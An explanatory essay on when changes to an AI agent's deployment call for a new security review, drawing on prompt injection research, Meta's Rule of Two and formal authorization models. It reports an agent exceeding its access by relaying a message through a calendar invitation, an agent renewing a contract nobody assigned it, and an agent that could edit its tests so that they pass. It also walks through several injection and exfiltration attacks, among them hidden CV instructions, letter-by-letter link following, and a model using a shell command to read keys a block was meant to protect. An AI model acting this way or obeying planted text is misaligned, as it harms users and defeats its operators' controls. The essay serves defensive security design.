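# When a change in an AI agent's deployment calls for a new security review

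## What a security analysis of an agent assumes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and calling other software to carry them out. Organizations use agents to answer questions from internal files, repair code, process invoices and handle outages. Before an agent starts work on real systems, a security team normally writes a security analysis, in which it judges how someone could attack the agent, how the agent could go wrong by itself, what harm would follow and which controls suffice. The permissions, limits and controls that the organization then adopts form the agent's security policy.

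A security judgement applies to the deployment that the team examined, but deployments change. A supplier adds a function to a tool, an internal wiki opens to contractors, or a newer model replaces the old one, and often nobody involved thinks of the change as a security matter. A full review after every such change would be unworkable, but with no reviews at all, a policy stays in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. Teams can instead use review triggers, which are conditions set in advance that prompt the team to re-examine all or part of a policy. To choose these triggers, the team first has to know what the analysis assumed.

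### From request to effect

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The model produces the plans and decisions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run. Tools are the services the model can call, such as email or an expense system; without them an agent could read a receipt but not file it. OpenAI warns that the harness does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation has to come from the machine or container underneath and from the controls around it. Most agents also hold credentials (keys, tokens or logins) that let them act on a system under some identity.

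Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and push the fix to a shared code repository. In the message flow set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the inputs. The harness passes these definitions to the model along with the developer's request. The model selects the push tool and specifies the repository, branch and files as arguments. The harness sends the call, the server presents a credential to the repository host, the host checks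 the credential, and the branch changes for everyone who uses it. The result goes back to the model, which reads it before choosing the next step.

Parts of this sequence can change even if no one changes the agent. The server's operator writes the tool definitions, and the specification allows the list of tools to change over time. The list can also depend on the authorization sent with the request, so a broader token can make new tools available. A server can label a tool as read-only, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post treats all such labels as hints, because an untrustworthy server can apply that label to a tool that deletes the user's files.

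### Able, permitted, asked

The repository host in the example checked a token but could not check whether the developer wanted that particular push. What an agent can do with its tools and credentials, what the policy permits it to do, and what someone asked it to do are separate, and much confusion about agent security comes from treating them as the same. Task authority is what someone has authorized the agent to do on their behalf. OpenAI writes that "A runtime credential is not task authority," and access to a tool doesn't grant that authority either.

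OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices flowing. The vendor and amount may be within limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic (2026) described similar cases with no attacker and no malfunction. In one, an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, a user tells an agent to clear out the past month's emails and those from a certain sender, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all emails that fit either one.

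Several designs try to make the distinction enforceable. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts a session declares beforehand the task's objective, the resources and types of action it needs, and anything off limits. The system checks that the agent's existing permissions cover the declared resources and actions, so declaring a task can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it. Such designs would stop a push to the wrong repository but would do little about a bad change to the right file, because the file and the action both match the declaration.

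*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a standing permission does not establish that a particular request is authorized. Users seem to want this distinction too. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether the system allowed an action, but also whether the action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

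An agent's permissions cannot always be fixed at the start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) separates a plan (how the agent might complete the task) from a policy (what it may do along the way) and argues that a new plan often requires a new policy. An agent debugging a program, for example, cannot know in advance which logs it will have to read. When the policy changes during the task, text that the agent has read can influence its permissions, which is a problem if an attacker wrote that text.

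### Why the model cannot be the boundary

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

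Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevented this by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's text, so that the database cannot read that text as a command. This defense depends on a grammar that distinguishes commands from data, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that natural language has no such grammar. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise points out that the model only ever predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it.

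Developers label text as coming from the user or from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent these labels internally and found that the style of the text tends to override them. Models represent text that sounds like a user's request as a user's request, even when it is labeled as a tool's output.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) also offers a proof that this kind of weakness has no complete cure inside the model. It considers an observer who sees one piece of the model's internal representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical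 distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Ordinary words such as "write" occur in both kinds of text and enter the model as the same vector, so some error is certain at that level. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions also overlap in the deeper layers. Given this overlap, and because untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls and finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a message, they conclude that no mechanism inside that shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention.

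The theorem rules out guaranteed resistance to injection, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed, and that rate may be low. It also does not apply to systems where something outside the model, such as a separate policy engine, decides which tool calls go through. In a security analysis, resistance to injection can therefore lower the estimated likelihood of harm, but something else has to limit the harm.

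### An approval is a conditional statement

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team assessed an agent that helps with incident response. The agent could read production logs, open and use a Slack channel, and draft a document about the incident afterwards. The team asked what untrusted content the agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much harm is still possible with the enforced controls in place (the blast radius), and what the team can observe. The team concluded that the agent took in no untrusted content, since logs and Slack are internal, and that it could write only new documents and Slack messages. At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines could end up in a channel that was already locked down. The monitoring system recorded every action. The team accepted the risk based on these answers.

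The answer "none" may be wrong, because production logs commonly record text that outsiders sent, such as a web address or the contents of a form field. Whether it was right depends on what those logs held. A reader can check the answer because it is written down, which is much of the value of writing an analysis this way. Clinton says the aim is to find the conditions under which one would approve a use, rather than to produce a verdict.

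An approval rests on the argument that the remaining harm is acceptable if the agent has a given task authority, reads content from given contributors, and holds given tools and credentials; if its errors can have at most given consequences; and if the model and the controls behave as they did in testing. When one of these premises fails, the approval loses its support, though the agent has not necessarily become dangerous, and someone has to find out whether another argument can justify the approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes deciding part of this in advance, with a "transition envelope" that lists the changes after which a permission may remain valid. The standard for acceptable harm also changes. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access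 is now routine.

### The conditions, and how each one changes

Task authority can change while the software stays the same. If the finance department tells the invoice agent that it may now renew subscriptions, the payment tool and spending limit stay the same, but the agent can now bind the company to contracts without anyone else making the decision.

Contributors are all the people who can write or alter content that the agent reads, whether or not they know the agent exists. If a support team starts forwarding customers' emails into an internal ticket queue, every customer can put text in front of any agent that reads the queue. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A new contributor is a possible source, and so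 matters more when the agent also has a sink.

An agent's tools and credentials determine its sinks, the actions an attacker could misuse. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that a connector that is read-only today may expose a write action after an update. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval, and the agent cannot detect the change. Engineers also often broaden credentials for convenience. For example, when a task fails because it needs a second repository and the token covers only one, an engineer replaces the token with one that covers every repository.

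The consequences of an agent's actions can grow even when the agent doesn't change. For example, a team might set up automatic deployment from a branch that used to wait for a weekly release. The agent's pushes to that branch, made with the same token as before, would then reach customers within minutes.

The literature treats two further things as conditions of the analysis, one of which is the model. In November 2025 Clinton's team moved the incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went to production, so the controls still worked. The old description of the agent's actions, that it created documents and sent Slack messages,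 was still literally true, but the agent could now get code written by sending a Slack message.

A security analysis also makes assumptions about controls. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched their agents more or less closely depending on trust, time and fatigue. An analysis that relies on an attentive human may therefore become weaker without any change to the system that could be logged. Limits built into a harness can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these stop holding as models improve.

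### Two example agents

The documentation agent answers employees' questions, such as how to claim travel costs, by searching reviewed internal documentation. It cannot change anything. Its approval rests on these assumptions:

- D1, task authority: it answers employees' questions from the documentation and does nothing else.
- D2, contributors: only employees can edit the documentation, and a second employee reviews each edit before the search tool can find it.
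- D3, tools: it can search and open pages. No tool can write, send a message or fetch an outside address.
- D4, credentials: it holds one token, with read access to documentation that every employee may see.
- D5, consequences: the worst outcome is an employee acting on a wrong answer. No other system acts on the answers automatically.
- D6, model: it runs the model version that the team tested.
- D7, controls: the documentation server itself enforces read-only access, and the harness displays answers as plain text, without loading links or images.

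The repository agent reads issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes) and code, holds a repository token and can push changes to a remote branch. It resembles a coding agent in OpenAI's guide, which may inspect a private repository, run approved tests and propose a fix for a parser bug, but may not put code into production. In OpenAI's scenario, text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The assumptions here are:

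- R1, task authority: it proposes fixes for issues that a maintainer has assigned to it. It does not merge, release or change settings.
- R2, contributors: only members of the private repository can write issues, comments or code. Outside code enters only through dependencies that the team has approved.
- R3, tools: it can read issues and files, run approved tests and push to a branch, through tool definitions that have not changed since approval.
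- R4, credentials: its token is short-lived, covers this one repository and cannot write to the main branch.
- R5, consequences: a bad push sits on its branch until a person merges it. No deployment, and no automated job with access to secrets, starts from that branch.
- R6, model: it runs the model version that the team tested.
- R7, controls: the repository host refuses any merge without human review, and the machine that runs the tests can reach only approved network addresses.

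The team that owns an agent does not control everything on these lists. It can keep D4 and R4 unchanged by itself. D2 depends on whoever administers the wiki, R3 depends partly on the operator of a tool server, and R5 depends on the engineers who maintain the build system, who may not know the agent exists.

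## Why documentation search and remote write access carry different risks

An attacker who gets text in front of either the documentation agent or the repository agent may be able to steer it, but could gain much more from steering the repository agent. This comparison assumes that an attack has already worked and that the rest of the assumptions D1–D7 and R1–R7 hold.

| | Documentation agent | Repository agent |
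|---|---|---|
| Who can plant text? | Employees, if a second employee lets the edit through | Any member of the repository, with no review before the agent reads an issue; authors of approved dependencies |
| What could the agent reach? | Pages that every employee may read anyway | Private code and issues, and the approved network addresses |
| What could it change? | Nothing | Any branch except the main one |
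| Can anyone undo the effect? | Correcting a page fixes the next answer, but not what an employee did after the last one | The team can delete a branch, but cannot recall code that has left the company |
| Who would notice? | The employee who asked, if they happen to know better | Whoever reviews the merge or reads the host's record of pushes |

The review in D2 may protect the documentation agent less than it seems to, because a reviewer and a model can see different text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for instructions aimed at AI systems. It found about 70% of the instructions in places a browser never displays, such as response headers, comments and metadata. Some instructions in the displayed text were also hidden, with tiny type or with letters in the background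 color. An employee who approves a wiki edit by looking at the finished page would miss such an instruction, but the search tool might still pass it to the model.

A hijacked documentation agent does little harm, but the harm is easy to miss. Its wrong answer appears on one user's screen and changes nothing that anyone monitors, whereas a push to a remote repository leaves an entry in the host's records.

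### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The third is easy to overlook because an agent can communicate without an email account. If it can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click, the web address can carry the stolen data. One MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, combined all three. It could read private repositories and public issues, which strangers can write, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

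Meta turned this test into a design rule, borrowing also from the Chromium browser project. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers choose no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same limit to an agent's properties within a session, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

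- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of the three properties. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private details (A and B) asks the user to confirm every booking or payment. A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms (A and C) runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent that changes production systems (B and C) reads only data filtered by who wrote it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

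The repository agent resembles Meta's internal coding agent. It has access to sensitive data (B) because its code is private, and it can change state (C) because it can push. The documentation agent has none of the three properties, as long as its pages contain nothing more sensitive than the travel policy. The documentation agent would need three changes to reach the forbidden combination, but the repository agent would reach it as soon as it read something written by an outsider.

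Arguably that has already happened, because R2 allows approved dependencies, and the agent may read setup instructions and error messages that outsiders wrote for them. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison imagines a package with instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a command that actually runs a second, malicious package. This looks like ordinary setup advice to an agent. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, someone should therefore approve the repository agent's pushes, but R7 requires human review only for merges.

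The limit applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes move from one pair to another. Meta describes an agent that browses the internet with A and C, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text the agent read on the internet is still in its context.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because its property C covers harmful changes, while the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled every pair of properties "safe," because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore write only where no important system is at stake,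 such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk."

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but under that definition B and C often arrive together. For example, push rights to a public repository of popular software bring both at once, because people install the code, which makes the repository a sensitive system. The repository contains no private data, so a team that has only the trifecta in mind might let an agent read strangers' issues and push fixes. A team that takes B to mean "private data" will count too few properties whenever the danger lies in what an agent can damage.

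Meta says the rule also does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less severe results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user blindly confirms a warning. Willison reports evidence that users do this. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission prompt, and only 13.6% refused it. Reviewing a finished code change is a different task, and reviewers may do better at it. Still, mid-session approval prompts look like a weak basis for allowing all three properties.

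### How much harm, and who would see it

Under Meta's rule, an agent that can push to one branch and an agent that can wipe a production database both have property C, so a team has to estimate the harm to distinguish them. Clinton's team asked four questions about its incident-response agent, covering untrusted content, actions, blast radius and observability. The answers are quite different for the two example agents.

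The documentation agent reads no untrusted content, so Clinton considers its agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. The repository agent reads untrusted content from dependencies and possibly other sources, so its access and the identity it acts under matter more. It can write, and Clinton treats read-only and read/write access as different concerns. For identity, his team prefers either a service account that does one job or the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for the outcome. If the repository agent pushed with a developer's token while that developer was away, the host's records might not show which of them had made the change.

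Clinton estimates blast radius by multiplying scope by severity. Scope ranges from one file to the whole organization, and severity ranges from an anomaly to a true incident. By this measure, the documentation agent could cause an annoyance for one employee at a time. The repository agent could expose the private code or plant a flaw in it, although R4 limits the scope to one repository. Both agents have an observability gap, because nothing in D1–D7 or R1–R7 establishes that logs distinguish the agent's actions from a user's or that the logs reach the security team.

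OpenAI divides the estimate of harm into three parts. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations open to an agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the controls enforced. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before a person or a separate control has to decide again.

By this last measure, the documentation agent's maximum completed effect is an answer on a screen, and an employee decides what to do about it. The repository agent can push to a shared branch, but a person decides whether to merge the change. Both effects are modest, but the repository agent's depends on R5. If an engineer sets up a job that runs automatically on every new branch and has access to the company's deployment keys, the agent's maximum completed effect becomes whatever that job can do with those keys.

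Having a person approve an agent's actions doesn't prevent every kind of harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it is sent, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, which could leak through another permitted path. OpenAI notes that disclosure can't always be undone.

### Turning one agent into the other

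Suppose the documentation agent is popular, and over a year its owners agree to five requests.

The company opens the documentation to contractors and adds suppliers' manuals to the search index. D2 no longer holds, and the agent gains property A because it now takes in untrusted content. An outsider could plant a sentence saying that expense claims now go to a different address, and the agent might repeat it to anyone who asks. The agent still has no secrets to reveal and can't change anything, so the worst outcome is still that an employee acts on a wrong answer, although someone may now have written that answer on purpose.

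Employees then want to know how much leave they have left, so the team extends the agent's token to personnel files. This change breaks D4 and makes outcomes worse than a wrong answer possible. The agent has A and B, which Meta permits because the agent has no way to send data out. But the token can read everybody's file regardless of who is asking, so a curious employee might get a colleague's salary from the agent without any injection. Meta's rule does not cover this problem of excessive privileges. The team could prevent it by having the personnel system check each request against the permissions of the person asking.

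Next, someone adds a tool that fetches web pages so that the agent can look up train fares. This breaks D3 and completes the trifecta, though few people would call it write access. The team had concluded that a hijacked agent could not send data to an attacker, but now it can do so by putting the data in the address of a page it requests.

Restricting which addresses an agent can open helps, but it is easy to get wrong. Willison describes a flaw that Ayush Paul found in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's Claude. The tool would open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or linked from a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The sequence of requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from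 following links on pages it had fetched.

Limiting the agent to approved sites can also leave gaps. Clinton calls such a list the strongest control against prompt injection because it stops a compromised agent from sending data to an address the attacker controls. This is true only if the attacker cannot receive data at any approved address. According to Willison, the security firm Prompt Armor showed in January 2026 that an agent in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers, whose address was on the approved list. The repository agent's team should check whether an attacker could receive data at any address it has approved under R7.

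The fourth request is for answers about the company's software, so an engineer gives the agent a repository token. The agent's tools only read code, but the token also allows writing. If the agent can read the token, the team can no longer judge the agent's power by its list of tools, because an attacker who steals the token can use it without the agent. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not invalidate a token already issued, so switching off the agent might not end the attack.

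This kind of theft is plausible. Willison recounts an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity in which researchers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The tool blocked the model from opening the file that held the user's cloud keys, but the model printed the file with a shell command instead. Clinton wants agents to run in environments that never hold a credential worth stealing. In Anthropic's hosted system, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to each request, so the agent can use the access but cannot copy the token.

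Finally, the team adds a push tool so that the agent can correct outdated comments in the code. The earlier conclusion that the agent cannot change anything is no longer true. An attacker can now use the agent to alter code that other people will build on. The agent's own errors also matter more, because a misunderstood request can damage a shared branch. Other agents that read the branch will also read what this one wrote, so an injection can spread from one agent to the next.

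The effect of push rights depends on what the agent could already read and send. At this point the documentation agent is more dangerous than the repository agent because both can push, but the documentation agent also reads outsiders' text, holds personnel files and can send requests to the open web. To approve it on the same terms, the team would have to reverse the first three changes and restrict the token. The last two changes alone, with a token limited as in R4 and the safeguards of R5 and R7, would have produced an agent close to the repository agent.

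### What an average loss can show

An invented example shows how such changes multiply. An agent reads 10,000 pages a month, 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, 1% of hostile pages succeed, and each success costs the company $100. The expected monthly loss is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1. The same calculation with more hostile pages, a larger loss, or both gives:

| | $100 lost per success | $100,000 lost per success |
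|---|---|---|
| 1 page in 10,000 hostile | $1 a month | $1,000 a month |
| 1 page in 100 hostile | $100 a month | $100,000 a month |

Opening the documentation to outsiders moves an agent down the table, and giving it power over valuable systems moves it to the right. If two teams each review one of these changes against the original approval, one will see an increase of $99 a month and the other $999. Both teams might accept that, but the two changes together add $99,999 a month. A reviewer therefore has to compare a change with the agent as it is now, including every change others have approved since the original approval.

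An average monthly loss also doesn't show how large or frequent the individual losses are. If hostile pages are rare and each loss is $100,000, an average of $1,000 a month means one loss about every eight years, so the team can learn almost nothing about the risk from a first year without losses.

The assumed rate of 1 hostile page in 10,000 is high for the public web. In their main sample of 1.2 billion addresses, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000, and many of these were defensive, such as a site owner telling AI systems not to reuse personal details. They searched for known phrases, so they will have missed instructions with unusual wording. The pages were clustered on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so most agents would meet none and a few would meet many. Google ran a similar search on several snapshots of the web and found 32% more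 malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, though few were sophisticated. These figures are of little use for estimating the risk from a company's ticket queue, where an attacker can choose which agent to address.

The main problem with the formula is that it keeps the number of hostile pages fixed, even when the loss per success rises a thousandfold in the table. In practice, larger potential gains attract more attacks. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the company loses. At a 1% success rate, each reading of a planted page is worth $1 to the attacker when the loss is $100, and $1,000 when the loss is $100,000. An attacker might spend weeks on an attack worth $1,000 per reading, but would hardly spend an afternoon on one worth $1. The $1,000 in the top right of the table is therefore probably too low, because an agent with that much power would encounter more hostile pages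 than the table assumes.

The same reasoning explains why many weak systems go unharmed. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), mass attacks have to be profitable on average, and many are not, even when they would work against particular victims. This supports a light review for the documentation agent, but the agent loses this protection as it becomes more valuable to attackers. Google expects attacks to become more profitable, since more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to reduce their costs.

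Risk analysts debated this issue in terrorism well before anyone deployed AI agents. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticized the standard product formula partly because it ignores correlations among its terms. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) added that attackers do research before they act. In one of its examples, an attacker has one plan with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose the better plan, so the defender protects only that target. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the better plan will work, they switch plans when they learn it would fail. Protecting only the first target then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defense between both targets saves an expected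 576,000.

An attacker can easily try hundreds of phrasings on a copy of the model an AI agent uses, then plant only the one that works. A 1% success rate across all phrasings is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the planted one is to succeed. Measured rates also vary considerably with the model and the attack.

Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defense that minimizes the worst expected loss across all the attack probabilities that the defender cannot rule out. For agents, this favors limiting the loss from each successful attack, because the team can do that through token scopes, branch rules and network limits but cannot control how many people try. This approach leads to some unnecessary caution with agents that nobody would bother to attack, so it makes most sense where a single successful attack would do serious damage.

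### What can still go wrong in read-only search

Even in its original form, the documentation agent can give wrong answers. Planted text on the public web seems to target a model's output much more often than its data. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions across all their sources. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt or degrade an AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage, and 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or source. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Meta counts misinformation among the less severe results of an injection. That seems right for a question about travel expenses, but less clearly right if an engineer asks how to restore a database and runs the command in the answer.

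Cutting off outside communication does not solve this problem. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outbound network requests to block the last stage of data theft, but Willison notes, citing OpenAI's description, that an injection in an uploaded file or cached web page can still affect the accuracy of a response.

Search can also disclose information through the query. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram demonstrated this on Notion, a service for company notes and documents. He used a PDF with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. They directed Notion's agent to collect the names and revenues of a company's clients, put them into a web address and submit it as a search query. The search tool accepted web addresses, so the data could reach the attacker's server. Willison suggested removing support for web addresses as a short-term fix. D3 rules out this route for the documentation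 agent, because none of its tools can fetch an outside address. The team should still check where searches run, because a vendor that hosts the search engine receives every query, including one in which an employee names a client or describes a dispute with a manager.

Finally, D5 assumes that no other system acts on the answers automatically. If the repository agent starts asking the documentation agent how to configure a test, every employee who can edit the documentation can get text to an agent with push rights. R2 then fails, even though nobody has changed the repository agent's tools or token. If contractors and suppliers can also edit the documentation, the two agents together have all three of Meta's properties, although each agent alone still passes Meta's test.

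Clinton assessed a similar combination, the incident-response agent that asked a coding agent for a fix. He judged that, with human review in place, the worst result would be an uploaded code change containing a line from the production logs. The merge review in R7 would protect the main branch in the same way, but the agent could still push to other branches without review.

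## Formal models of when a permission survives a change

The documentation agent became dangerous through five changes that its owners approved one at a time. At each step, nothing required them to check whether the earlier approval still covered the agent. Coding agents on the market have a similar gap. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight of them store approvals and finds that permission given for one task can stay in force in later tasks and sessions, where the agent acts without asking again.

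Two papers from 2026 try to define exactly when a permission should survive a change. Both build on older ideas in computer security. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Usage control re-evaluates a permission during use, rather than only at the start. In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a system checks a condition, the condition changes, and the system acts on the old result. The change is usually to a file or some other protected resource, but with agents, the holder of the permission can change too.

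### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

A user approves an agent with a particular model, memory, set of tools and task. Later some of these change, but the session and its credentials are still live. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, by Zhaoxi Zhang and Xiaomei Zhang, calls this the problem of authorization continuity. The problem is to decide whether the old grant (a specific permission, given at a particular time and for a particular purpose) is still valid, how much authority should be active if it is, and what limit must stay fixed whatever happens in the session.

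In this model, a grant fixes three things when the user issues it. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of effects the agent may ever cause under the grant. An effect is a type of action paired with its target, such as an update to a named remote branch. The initial active authority, P_0, is the part of B the agent can use from the start. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant may survive.

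For the repository agent, B might include reading the repository and its issues, editing a local copy, running approved tests and pushing to any branch except the main one. P_0 might include all of these except pushing. The envelope might cover the agent revising its plan and moving from testing to pushing, but not a new model or tool.

As the work goes on, the software that runs the agent can propose a different active authority, P_t^prop. A monitor outside the agent's control then applies one rule:

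P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

The active authority at time t consists of the permissions that are in both the proposal and the ceiling B. If the repository agent's harness proposes adding the right to push and the right to publish a package, the rule removes the right to publish because B never contained it. Nobody has to be consulted about the removal, and only a new grant from the user can replace B.

The monitor checks the envelope separately from the ceiling B. It records the kind of every change since the grant began, and if the envelope doesn't include one of those kinds, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even when everything the agent can do still lies within B. Suppose the team moves the repository agent to another supplier's model and leaves its tools and token alone. The possible effects are the same as before, but this isn't the agent the team approved, so the grant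 stops until somebody renews it. If a permitted change leads to a proposal that exceeds B, the monitor trims the proposal and the grant continues. A team needs the envelope to catch unapproved changes that stay within B, and the ceiling to limit what a surviving grant allows.

### Why authority may shrink freely but grow only on evidence

The monitor accepts any reduction in active authority, since giving something up cannot add an effect. Growth within B must meet an evidence condition written into the grant. A swap, such as giving up access to a local secret in exchange for access to a remote service, must also meet that condition because it allows the agent to do something it could not do before.

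Zhang and Zhang show that the permissions a task needs can change during the task. If a new test runner reports its results to a remote server, every way of finishing the tests now requires network access, whereas replacing an online check with a local one reduces the need. Letting authority follow the need automatically would be simpler, but the system works out the need from the agent's own state and plan. An attacker who has steered the agent has therefore also steered its stated need, and such a system would grant the permissions the attacker wanted.

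Evidence can have the same weakness. Suppose the repository agent gains the right to push once its tests pass. If the agent can edit the tests, it can make them pass, and so can anyone who has hijacked it. The only guarantee against an attacker is then the ceiling, as if the agent had held the right to push all along. The test condition still stops an honest agent from pushing broken code. To get a guarantee tighter than B, the team needs a condition that the session can't satisfy by itself, such as a maintainer's signature or an evaluation that runs where the agent has no access.

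An agent's authority also tends to grow over time. Evidence that the agent's tests passed doesn't expire by itself, and the simplest software keeps proposing the most authority it has ever justified. The paper recommends dropping any permission that the agent hasn't used for some number of steps. This reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes but doesn't lower the limit on what an attacker can do, because the attacker can regain the permission the same way as before.

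### The non-amplification theorem

The main result says that no sequence of changes can take an agent's effects beyond what users granted. If four assumptions hold, every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling that a user issued. Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor has verified an action a to be requesting, and Eff(S, a) for the effects that the action really has when the agent is in state S. The proof for a single grant is one line:

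Eff(S_t, a_t) ⊆ Req(a_t) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

What the action does is within what it requested, the monitor admits only requests within the active authority, and the active authority is within the ceiling. Nearly all the difficulty is in building a system for which the assumptions are true:

- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor. If the repository agent can read its own token and push from a command line that the monitor does not control, the theorem does not apply.
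- An action must not do more than the monitor believes it requests. This fails if a tool described as pushing one branch also updates another.
- All active authority, including any that the agent passes to a subagent, must lie within a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent must be unable to alter the monitor.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy, and published security flaws suggest that products often break it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed flaws from three deployed agent products in which the product did something that an approval did not cover. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, a user approved running a script, and its contents changed before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product executed more than the approval covered, such as a command whose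 arguments the screen had not shown. A perfect transition envelope would not have helped with those 12. The sample is small and covers only flaws that vendors fixed and published, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

A more detailed version of the theorem replaces the second assumption with a requirement that the monitor never underestimate what the agent could bring about by chaining permitted actions. Nobody can compute this exactly for an agent that runs shell commands, since that would mean solving the halting problem, so a real monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes stop harmless work. This version also requires the monitor to justify each action under a single grant, since two narrow grants could together permit something that neither was meant to allow.

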